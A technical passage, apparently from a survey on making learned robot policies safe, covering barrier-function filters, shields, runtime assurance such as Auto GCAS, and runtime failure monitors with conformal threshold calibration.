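This is the barrier condition, where $u$ is the command, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\gamma$ is a gain that engineers choose. If in every safe state the robot has at least one command that satisfies the condition, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

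Far from the wall, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the margin $h$ is zero, so it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

The right-hand side shrinks but never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

In the wall example, $h$ falls at the robot's approach speed, so that speed can be at most $\gamma h$. With 0.3 metres left and a gain of 2 per second, the cap is 0.6 metres per second, and the filter cuts a command of 1.0 to 0.6. At 0.1 metres, the cap is 0.2 metres per second. A robot that starts 0.3 metres away and always drives at the cap has about 4 centimetres left after one second and keeps slowing down.

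### Finding the nearest safe command

Most commands have several components, such as a gripper's velocity in three directions, and the filter has to decide which of them to change. It uses a model of how the robot moves:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

The term $f(x)$ covers changes that happen whatever the robot does, such as a person walking closer, and $g(x)\,u$ is the effect of the command. Inserting this model into the barrier condition gives

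$$\nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

At any given moment, the command $u$ is the only unknown. The condition therefore has the simple form $a \cdot u \ge b$, with $a = g(x)^{\top}\nabla h$ and $b = -\gamma h - \nabla h \cdot f$. All permitted commands lie on one side of a flat boundary. The filter looks for the one closest to the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$:

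$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \cdot u \ge b$$

The shortest way from a point to a flat boundary is the perpendicular, so the answer for one hazard is

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{policy}} + \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{b - a \cdot u_{\text{policy}}}{\|a\|^2}\right) a$$

If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Suppose the robot drives diagonally, at 1.0 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.6 and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

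Each additional hazard adds a condition of the same form. The result is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and reliably when a solution exists. Sometimes the conditions conflict and there is no solution. If a person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second and is 0.1 metres from the margin, a gain of 2 limits the closing speed to 0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or faster. But if the margin around a shelf starts 5 centimetres behind the robot, the same rule limits its retreat to 0.1 metres per second. No command satisfies both conditions, so the robot needs a fallback.

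### Delay and braking

The cap of 0.6 metres per second is correct only if the distance is up to date. If the measurement is 0.1 seconds old and the robot has been driving at 1.0 metres per second, it has already covered 0.1 of the 0.3 metres, so the cap should be 0.4 metres per second. A filter can correct for this by subtracting the distance the robot covers during the delay from the measured distance.

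The gain also has to suit the brakes. A robot that follows the cap must decelerate at $\gamma v$, where $v$ is its current speed. With a gain of 2, Or's warehouse robot would need to brake at 1.2 metres per second squared when moving at 0.6 metres per second, which it can do because it brakes at 1.6. At its full speed of 1.2 metres per second it would need 2.4, so its gain can be at most about 1.3 per second. A higher gain lets a robot stay fast for longer but needs stronger brakes.

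In practice, a robot that has had its filter running all along would already have slowed down by the time 0.3 metres remain. The hard case is an obstacle that appears suddenly. From 1.0 metres per second, the warehouse robot needs 0.31 metres to stop, so even full braking would leave it about a centimetre inside the margin. Engineers can build this into the safe set by including the braking distance:

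$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the margin and $a_{\text{brake}}$ is the deceleration. A state is now safe only if the robot can still stop before the margin. At 1.0 metres per second and 0.3 metres from the margin, $h$ is already slightly negative.

### Shields

Before each short stretch of motion, a shield calculates the path the robot would take if it completed the stretch and then braked to a standstill. If the whole path is clear, the robot may start. If it isn't, the robot carries out the stop that the shield verified one step earlier, so it always has a tested way to stop.

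Suppose a mobile robot drives at 0.8 metres per second in stretches of a quarter of a second, and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. Each stretch covers 0.2 metres and stopping takes another 0.2, so the robot needs 0.4 metres of clear floor to start a stretch. With 1.0 metres clear, it starts stretches at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 metres. After the fourth, only 0.2 metres remain, so the test fails and the robot brakes, stopping exactly at the end of the clear floor.

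A barrier filter with a gain of 2 would have started slowing the same robot 0.4 metres before the limit. The shield lets the robot keep full speed until 0.2 metres before the limit, but it must then brake at full force until it stops.

Moving people make the test much stricter, because the software has to account for every place a person could reach before the robot stands still. In this example, one stretch of motion and the stop take 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to move 1.2 metres in any direction. Small robot arms have an advantage because they stop sooner. Legged robots have a further problem. A humanoid in mid-step may not be able to stand still, so its verified motion has to end in a stable posture.

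### A trusted controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time. A simple, trusted controller takes over when the machine reaches a boundary. It replaces the complex controller's commands entirely instead of editing them as a filter would. Engineers place the boundary so that the trusted controller can still recover from the worst state the machine could reach before the next test.

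The US Air Force has used this principle for years in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), although the "complex controller" there is usually a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system, which prevents pilots from flying intact aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

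The system combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain. According to AFRL, it scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected path and starts an automatic recovery "at the last instant". Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter fleet, has requirements for the system that include preventing ground collisions and activating only when necessary. Defence Blog reports that it runs in the background without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

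A rough calculation with illustrative values shows how late the "last instant" is. If an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, it loses 100 metres of height while it rolls upright for one second, and about 140 more while it pulls out at five times the force of gravity. The recovery has to begin about 240 metres above the ground, plus a margin, when the aircraft is 2.4 seconds from impact. If it began two seconds earlier, the system would take control 200 metres higher, where a fighter pilot may well be diving on purpose. If the system often takes control for no reason, pilots are likely to override it or want it switched off.

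*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, September 2016) describes a cockpit video of what was then considered the fourth confirmed save. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 saves. The two pages probably date from different times.

The rescue of the unconscious pilot is strong evidence for the system, because he could not have recovered the aircraft himself. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the aircraft pulled up needlessly or too late. AFRL, the system's developer, also states that the design can prevent 98% of these crashes.

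Aircraft have two advantages that robots lack. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it years in advance, and the air above is usually empty. A robot arm in a kitchen has to find obstacles as it works, and there may be another obstacle in any direction it retreats.

### AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, which applies a barrier filter to VLAs without retraining them. AEGIS is built for robot arms working among household objects, where the filter has to detect hazards itself from camera images.

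A general vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds the carton in the image. The software uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn that region into a cloud of points in space, removes stray points, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

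The function $h$ is the distance between the carton's ellipsoid and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. The software turns this plane to find the largest distance, so that the filter doesn't restrict the gripper more than necessary. As long as $h$ stays positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids.

Hu and colleagues use a gain of 10 per second and correct commands 20 times a second. With 3 centimetres left, the gripper may approach at 0.3 metres per second, which can cover half that distance in one 50-millisecond cycle. At this correction rate, a gain above 20 would let the gripper cross the whole distance in a single cycle, so filters that run slowly also need low gains.

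Each correction takes 0.356 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, less than 2% of the cycle. That figure excludes the time a large vision-language model takes to name an obstacle, which is far longer.

AEGIS was tested in 1,600 episodes of 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, with obstacles added either close to the target or directly in the robot's path. The policy was π0.5. The table shows the results when the arm could both move and rotate its gripper.

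| Task group | Collision-free: π0.5 alone | Collision-free: with AEGIS | Success: π0.5 alone | Success: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot four times as likely to finish an episode without a collision. It also raised task success on average, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. When the researchers allowed only movement without rotation, 77.9% of episodes were free of collisions.

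Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real Franka arm. They report that π0.5 hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they show these tasks only on video and give no success rates for them.

### ATACOM

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, attached a different kind of filter to learned policies. ATACOM doesn't search for the nearest safe command. It works out in which directions the robot can currently move without breaking a constraint, and uses the policy's output as instructions for moving along those directions:

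$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The matrix $B(s)$ contains the permitted directions in state $s$. Near the table, for example, it shrinks the downward part of a command and largely keeps the sideways part. The term $a_{\text{drift}}$ compensates for changes that don't come from the command. The term $a_{\text{err}}$ is active only when the robot has broken a constraint, perhaps because somebody bumped the arm, and moves the robot back within the constraint.

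The researchers covered critical parts of a real Franka arm with virtual spheres and required each sphere to stay inside the workspace and outside boxes around the obstacles. AEGIS protects only the gripper. The policy, a version of π0, supplied commands at 15 Hz. ATACOM recalculated its correction at 60 Hz, which left about 17 milliseconds for each calculation and allowed four corrections per command.

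In three pick-and-place tasks, π0 alone frequently hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Tölle and colleagues report that every run with ATACOM was safe, while the average success rate stayed similar. The success rate rose in the easiest task, where the arm stopped driving into the table and gripped the object better, and fell somewhat in the other two. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with ATACOM, up from 23 without it. In the task with a ball next to a large box, the time rose from 23 to 30 seconds.

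The same researchers tested ATACOM on air hockey, which requires much faster motion. They trained a policy called Octo on 500 demonstrations of a simulated arm hitting a puck into a goal. The demonstrations were safe, but the trained policy still broke the limits heavily, which is direct evidence that safe training data alone doesn't make a policy safe. With ATACOM, the policy broke none of the limits in simulation and scored about as often.

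Both results depend on constraints that people supplied. For the pick-and-place tests, Tölle and colleagues drew the obstacle boxes themselves to make sure the boxes were reliable. Those tests therefore show how well ATACOM enforces correct limits, while the AEGIS tests also include errors in finding the obstacles.

### Letting a language model write the rules

A robot shouldn't carry a glass of water over a laptop, but a distance function can't express why. A language model can work out the reason from a description of the scene, but this may take seconds. Several research groups therefore use a language model to set the constraints and a fast program to enforce them.

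RoboGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, does this for a robot's plans. Its language model receives general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. It can combine a rule such as "don't block emergency exits" with a map that shows a fire door to derive the rule that the robot must never stop in front of that door. It writes these rules in temporal logic, the kind of formal language that Huang and colleagues used to score rollouts. A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with the rules. If they conflict, the program looks for a plan that obeys every rule and stays as close as possible to the user's request.

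RoboGuard resembles a barrier filter, but it corrects a list of steps rather than a velocity. The arm can still hit a shelf while carrying out a plan that passes, so RoboGuard also needs a lower-level motion filter.

Other systems connect the language model to the motion filter directly. Tölle and colleagues describe work by Brunke and others in which a language model turns a task description into limits on the robot's states and actions, and barrier functions enforce those limits. For example, a rule to keep a cup upright could become a maximum tilt of 15 degrees. If the cup is already tilted by 10 degrees, a filter with a gain of 2 multiplies the remaining 5 degrees by 2 and lets the tilt grow by at most 10 degrees per second. The language model can write such limits before the task starts, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

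Rules that depend on who or what is nearby can go out of date while the robot moves. Suppose a vision-language model needs half a second to determine whether an object beside the arm is a box or a person's hand. If a hand arrives just after the camera takes the picture, the filter still uses the small margin meant for a box. Always using the larger margin for a hand would avoid this, but then the arm couldn't work in a narrow space.

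A compromise is to widen the margin as the verdict gets older. The margin might be 5 centimetres immediately after a picture that shows a box, widen towards 20 while no new verdict arrives, and shrink again when the next picture confirms the box. The system has to measure the verdict's age from when the camera took the picture. If it measures from the model's answer, the margin is too small by the amount it would have grown during the computation.

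### What the guarantees depend on

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle under AEGIS, yet 31% of their episodes with full motion included a collision. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In the tests, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the step that filters out stray points also deleted part of the obstacle. Parts of the arm that the safety filter doesn't cover could also hit things.

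Kim and colleagues recommend separating formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence for this reason. The proof establishes how the filter behaves when its inputs are correct, while the 68.9% figure measures the whole system, including perception.

A filter's guarantee needs three things to be right: the estimate of the current state, the model of how the robot moves, and the list of hazards. Small errors in the first two do limited harm. If the robot overestimates the distance to a wall by 3 centimetres, it can end up 3 centimetres inside the margin. If it may approach up to $e$ metres per second faster than its command, the barrier condition weakens to

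$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - e$$

and $h$ can fall to $-e/\gamma$ but no further. With an error of 0.05 metres per second and a gain of 2, that is 2.5 centimetres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), which contains the theory behind ATACOM, reaches a similar result: disturbances can cause violations, but the violations stay within a bound. Engineers can add that bound to the margin and keep the wall safe.

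No reasonable margin compensates for an obstacle that is missing from the map. In Or's warehouse example, the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second and has only 0.8 metres of clear aisle ahead. Subtracting the 0.2-metre margin and the 0.3 metres the robot covers before braking leaves 0.3 metres. With correct information, a filter with a gain of 2 would cap the speed at 0.6 metres per second and trigger the brakes at once, and the robot would stop about 5 centimetres from the obstacle.

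Suppose the obstacle is a pallet that somebody put down after the robot last updated its map, and the map shows 2 metres of free floor. The calculation leaves 1.5 metres and gives a cap of 3 metres per second, so the command passes unchanged. The cap falls as the robot drives, and reaches 1.2 metres per second after 0.9 metres, when 1.1 metres remain on the map. But the pallet is only 0.8 metres from where the robot started, so the robot hits it at full speed before the filter makes its first correction.

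Every part of this system works as designed, but Or argues that it lacks a test of whether the map is good enough to act on. In Or's view, barrier functions are a strong tool for keeping motion within physical limits, but they can't determine whether the state estimate is valid.

One remedy is to assume that any floor the robot hasn't recently observed is occupied. The robot would then have slowed before the blind part of the aisle. But it would also slow down in every empty aisle with a poor view, and a warehouse would decide partly on economic grounds how much of this slowing to accept.

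The list of hazards can be incomplete even when the robot's position and map are perfect. AEGIS protects against one obstacle at a time, so it does not prevent a collision with a second carton on the other side of the gripper. A collision filter would not have helped with the bottle standing on the coffee can, because engineers must exempt the object to be grasped from the list of obstacles. Keeping the bottle from falling requires a rule about which objects rest on others, and a person or model has to supply that rule beforehand.

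### When corrections make the task fail

Each correction moves the robot away from where the policy's command would have taken it. If the training demonstrations rarely passed through the new position, the policy's next actions may be poor, and the filter may have to correct those as well. Hu and colleagues observed with AEGIS that avoiding an obstacle could take the robot to positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where it might behave erratically and fail to return to its goal.

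This is a likely reason why success on the long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Each figure comes from 400 episodes, so chance would rarely produce such a gap. The filter also has more opportunities to intervene during long tasks. But Hu and colleagues didn't report how success varied with the number of corrections, so the link between the two is an inference. When the filter controlled only movement, not rotation, success on the same tasks rose from 35.8% to 43.8%. Corrections therefore don't always lower success on long tasks, and their effect may depend on which parts of the motion the filter can change.

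The filter can also stop a robot completely. If the policy commands the gripper to move straight at a box, the nearest safe command is to slow down in front of it. The original command has no sideways component to keep, so the gripper comes to rest, and the policy may repeat the same command until time runs out. The robot is safe but can't finish unless a planner finds a way around the box or the policy responds to the new image by trying another direction.

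Correcting some actions in a chunk can also make the later ones wrong. Suppose a policy outputs ten velocity commands and the filter reduces five of them by 0.4 metres per second, for 50 milliseconds each. The gripper is then 10 centimetres short of its planned position. If the robot carries out the rest of the chunk anyway, it may close its gripper before reaching the object. Discarding the remaining actions after a large correction and requesting a new chunk would avoid this, but the robot would have to pause while the policy computes.

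Tölle and colleagues respond to the general worry by arguing that ATACOM preserves the meaning of the policy's commands as far as possible, so it needs no special training. Their results support this for short tasks, where the main drawback was a few seconds' delay. Success dropped most clearly on their hardest task, which had up to three obstacles. They consider this reasonable because the constraints make the task itself harder. For example, a path around a box is longer than one through it.

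The success rate also makes an unfiltered robot look better than it is, because it counts episodes with collisions. In the AEGIS tests, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes, so at most 17.1% were both safe and successful. Since it reached its goal in 57.8%, at least 70% of its successes involved a collision. With AEGIS, the two rates add up to 136.4%, so at least 36.4% of episodes were both safe and successful. The filter therefore at least doubled the overall rate of safe success.

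The same calculation is inconclusive for the long tasks. Safe success was at most 16.5% without the filter and between 6.1% and 46.3% with it. Hu and colleagues propose extending the training data to cover the places a filter tends to push the robot to. Developers could collect this data by running the filter during demonstrations, so the policy learns to continue from a corrected position. Tölle and colleagues collected their demonstrations without ATACOM.

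## Predicting failure while the task is running

A filter enforces only the limits it is given. If the gripper closes just short of the cup, the arm carries nothing to the shelf. The task fails, even though the arm hits nothing and stays within every limit on speed and force. If the gripper catches the cup by its rim instead, the cup may fall halfway to the shelf. Engineers can't write a rule for every such mistake, so researchers build monitors that learn what a failing attempt looks like.

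Most of these monitors compute a failure score at each step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in what they compute the score from. Researchers test a monitor by running a policy many times and comparing the alarms with the outcomes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures.

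### Features inside the policy

As a VLA turns an image into actions, it computes internal features, which are long lists of numbers. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) examined whether these features change when an attempt goes wrong. They plotted the features of one VLA, π0-FAST, during ten long tabletop tasks from LIBERO. The features from failing attempts at different tasks drifted into the same region of the plot. In one attempt, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

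Their monitor feeds the features of the model's last layer, $e_t$, into a small network $g$. One version adds up the results as the rollout goes on:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_i)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so a step that looks normal adds almost nothing to the score and a suspicious one adds almost 1. Another version uses an LSTM, a small network with a memory of earlier steps. Training requires only the outcome of each rollout, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. Either version adds less than a millisecond because the VLA already computes the features.

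Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three VLAs in LIBERO and on a reproduction of π0 in another simulator. They held some tasks out of training because a VLA may be given new tasks for which nobody has collected failures. The summing version's AUC averaged 81% on the tasks used in training and 78% on the held-out tasks, where it ranged from 73% for π0 to 85% for the reproduction. It also did better than the other monitors they tried on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks. But in two failures they show from that arm, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

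In the same tests, a policy's own confidence was a poor predictor of failure. Gu and colleagues tried four scores based on the probabilities that the VLAs assigned to their own actions, and the average AUCs were between 48% and 62%.

### Unfamiliar images and scattered plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful rollouts, because collecting failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings. FIPER raises an alarm when the robot's images look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action also seems uncertain.

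To detect unfamiliar images, FIPER passes the policy's image features to two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful rollouts. The second network does this well only on similar images, so a large distance between the two outputs indicates a new situation.

A new situation isn't always a problem, because policies can often cope with an object of a slightly different size. FIPER therefore has the policy generate a batch of action chunks from the same image and checks how widely they scatter. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and computes the entropy of the planned positions at each step of the chunk:

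$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the samples that fall in cell $c$. If half the samples pass a box on the left and half on the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, although the two routes are far apart. If the samples scatter evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. With a simple measure of spread, the two good routes would look like confusion.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few steps so that one odd image doesn't stop the robot. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with changes such as new block sizes and a rotated rope. They also tried a version that raises the alarm when either score is high.

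| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Both scores high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule gives the earliest warning but is useless because it stops nearly every rollout at the start. A warning time therefore means little without the false alarm rate. The sensitive version that Römer and colleagues prefer would also be hard to use, because it flags about one in three successful attempts.

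Generating a batch of chunks takes time when the policy is large. FIPER's developers used smaller policies, each trained for one task. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) later ran FIPER with the VLA π0.5 on a data-centre graphics card. The policy took 67 milliseconds alone and 225 milliseconds with FIPER.

### Plans that change from one chunk to the next

A policy that predicts ten actions and executes five will predict the other five again in its next chunk. If the two versions disagree, the policy has changed its plan. A robot can go around a box on either side, but if it keeps switching between left and right, it may drive into the box.

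*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, an early monitor that compares a robot's successive plans. Two individual plans can differ by chance, so STAC samples many at each step and measures the distance between the old and new distributions. It adds up these distances over the rollout. In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 6% of the successes.

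The running total may make such results look better than they are. A successful rollout ends when the task is done, while a failed one often continues until time runs out, so its total has longer to grow. Römer and colleagues compared totals with sums over recent steps and concluded that the totals recognized failures mainly by their length. The summing version of SAFE could have the same problem, but length probably doesn't fully explain its results, because the LSTM version, which doesn't add up its outputs, reached almost the same AUC on new tasks (77%).

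Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, made the comparison much cheaper by using only the chunks the robot generates anyway. Their monitor computes the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts:

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\big\|a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t}\big\|^2$$

$H$ is the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ is the number the robot executes before it gets a new chunk, and $D$ is the number of values in each action. The term $a_{t+i\mid t-s}$ is the old prediction for time $t+i$, and $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the new one. ActProbe also measures the overall size of the commands, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task. The whole calculation takes about 3 milliseconds.

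Huang and colleagues measured how well ActProbe separates failures from successes in the first quarter of a rollout. Its average AUC was 76%, compared with 71% for the summing version of SAFE. On new tasks the gap was wider, at 74% and 65%. However, the first quarter depends on each rollout's length, so a failed attempt that runs to the time limit gives the monitor more steps than a quick success does. This may inflate every monitor's score in the comparison.

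ActProbe was also moved, without retraining, from a simulated arm to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1-D. In 11 of 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, it correctly predicted whether the robot would succeed, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for a version of STAC. ActProbe did best, but its result is poor. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so either a monitor that always raises an alarm or one that never does must be right in at least 12 of the 24.

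### The motion of objects and the result of the next action

A monitor can also track the scene instead of the policy. *RC-NF* (2026) describes one that compares the robot's state and the objects' paths with those expected for the task. It uses a normalizing flow, a network trained on successful rollouts to compute how probable an observed motion is. If a cup slides away from the gripper during a lift, that probability drops and the anomaly score rises.

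In a test with π0 on a real robot, RC-NF triggered either a new plan or a return to an earlier state within 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough for many slips and rolling objects but far too slow for an impact. RC-NF also outperformed earlier monitors on three kinds of anomaly in simulation, though its developers built the benchmark.

The methods described so far rely on evidence that already exists when the monitor runs, but the scene may still look fine when the policy proposes a movement that will cause a failure. Liu and colleagues therefore built ReAP with two parts. A detector estimates from the current image how likely the attempt is to fail. A predictor uses the same image features and the proposed action chunk to estimate what the features will be after the robot has carried out the chunk, and the detector then evaluates those predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either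 part passes its threshold.

To train the detector, Liu and colleagues labelled every image in a successful rollout with a risk of 0. In a failed rollout, the labels rise evenly from 0 for the first image to 1 for the last. This avoids marking the moment of failure by hand, but the labels are crude. If the robot worked perfectly for 80 of 100 steps and then dropped a cup, the detector still learns to give step 50 a risk of about 0.5.

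Replacing the robot's proposed action chunk with one from another attempt at the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, so the predictor responds to what the robot is about to do.

Across four combinations of policies and simulated tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%. Its alarms came on average 41% of the way through a failed rollout, counting each missed failure as 100%. On a real robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so the experiment doesn't show whether acting on them would have helped.

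| Monitor | Signal | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Internal features of the VLA | Under 1 ms |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and scattered plans | About 158 ms |
| STAC | Disagreement between chunks, many samples | About 157 ms |
| ActProbe | Disagreement between chunks, size of commands | About 3 ms |
| ReAP, detector | Current image | About 10 ms |
| ReAP, predictor | Predicted result of the next chunk | About 14 ms |

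The figures for FIPER, STAC and ReAP come from Liu and colleagues' tests with π0.5, and a small computer on a robot would take longer. SAFE, FIPER, STAC and ActProbe must also wait for the policy to produce a new chunk before they get new data. With the one-second chunks described earlier, a monitor that computes its result in 3 milliseconds can still be a second late. ReAP's detector avoids this wait because it needs only a camera image.

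### Asking a vision-language model what is going wrong

Some robots fail without behaving erratically. A policy may stall in front of a drawer, or put the cup in the wrong place without hesitating. Its action chunks are consistent with each other, so STAC has little to detect. In tests that mostly produced such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model and called the pair Sentinel. The model receives a description of the task and a video made from the images so far. It also receives the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike. It then reasons in writing about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure".

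In the box-closing task, GPT-4o needed video to tell failures from successes. Given a single image, it called every rollout a failure. With video, it caught 77% of the failures and wrongly flagged 9% of the successes. Most of these failures involved erratic motion, which STAC is better suited to detect. In ten failed and ten successful attempts by a real robot to push a chair into place, STAC caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

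GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply. A vision-language model has to process many images and then generate its reasoning word by word, and in this case the request also had to travel to a remote server. The stiffness adaptor described earlier gets an answer from such a model about once a second, which is still too slow to save a falling cup.

Sentinel therefore uses different monitors for erratic motion and stalled tasks. Erratic motion can knock something over at any moment, so it needs the faster monitor. Agia and colleagues reason that a stalled task doesn't need an immediate response, so the language model can take longer to assess it.

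That division works for a stalled robot but not for every failure without erratic behavior. When the robot lifts the coffee can with the bottle on top, the policy may be entirely consistent, so STAC would not raise an alarm. The language model may well recognize the mistake, but only after the bottle has fallen. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, acknowledges that the two categories may not cover every kind of failure.

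### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold according to how many false stops the developer will accept. It needs data only from successful rollouts.

The developer records $n$ successful rollouts and notes the highest failure score in each. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false stops, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these peak scores, with

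$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 rollouts and a target of 5%, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

If the next normal rollout takes place under the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance of happening.

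A robot that completes 1,000 normal rollouts a day may make about 50 false stops, or about one every ten minutes in an eight-hour shift. If another 20 rollouts a day fail and the monitor catches 16 of them, 50 of its 66 alarms are false.

Reducing this to one false stop a day means setting $\alpha$ to 0.1%, which requires at least 999 successful rollouts. With exactly 999, the threshold would be the highest peak among them, and the monitor would miss more failures. The Sentinel and FIPER studies used only ten successful rollouts for each real task, so the formula can't guarantee a false-stop rate below one in eleven, or about 9%.

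The 5% is also an average over all the sets of rollouts the developer might have recorded. With one set of 99, the true rate could easily be between about 2% and 10%, or 20 to 100 false stops a day.

Scores normally rise and fall during a task, so many monitors use a threshold that changes with time. One method calibrates the whole threshold curve so that a normal rollout has a chosen probability of staying below it from start to end. A simpler method sets a separate threshold at each moment, so each moment has its own chance of a false alarm. If a rollout had 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of normal rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm. Römer and colleagues got FIPER's best results with this simpler method, but they state that their guarantee doesn't cover it.

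FIPER flagged more successful rollouts as failures than its targets allowed. The researchers averaged their results over targets of 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%. FIPER flagged 35% of successes with the simple threshold, and 13% to 16% with the two kinds of threshold that the guarantee covers. The difference probably has several causes. The tests included altered scenes, for which the guarantee doesn't hold, and the researchers used the same rollouts to train FIPER and to calibrate it.

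The false-stop rate also depends on how monitors are combined. If the robot stops only when two monitors agree, the rate can't exceed that of either monitor alone. If either one can stop the robot, their rates can add up. ReAP lets either monitor stop the robot, so an average target of 15% for each permits up to 30% for the pair.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calibration set contains no failures. A monitor that output random numbers regardless of what the robot did would get the same 5% guarantee. The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. If somebody moves the camera or buys a different kind of cup, normal rollouts may score higher than any in the calibration set, and the robot may stop constantly. Scores can also become too low to trigger a stop, which is more dangerous because nobody notices when a monitor stops raising alarms.

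### Whether one monitor works for different policies

Liu and colleagues ran the same monitors on four policies, training or calibrating each monitor again for each policy. Their main tables don't list missed failures and false alarms separately, but three of the measures they report determine both. One of these is the balanced time-weighted accuracy (bTWA), which resembles balanced accuracy but gives a caught failure less credit the later the alarm comes. If $T_{\text{det}}$ is the average alarm time, with missed failures counted as 1, the share of successes without an alarm is

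$$\text{TNR} = 2\,\text{bTWA} - 1 + T_{\text{det}}$$

The share of failures caught then follows from the balanced accuracy. For the summing version of SAFE, FIPER and the complete ReAP, this gives the following rounded values:

| Policy | SAFE: caught / false alarms | FIPER: caught / false alarms | ReAP: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 49% / 12% | 69% / 7% | 81% / 27% |
| π0 | 84% / 11% | 85% / 12% | 78% / 5% |
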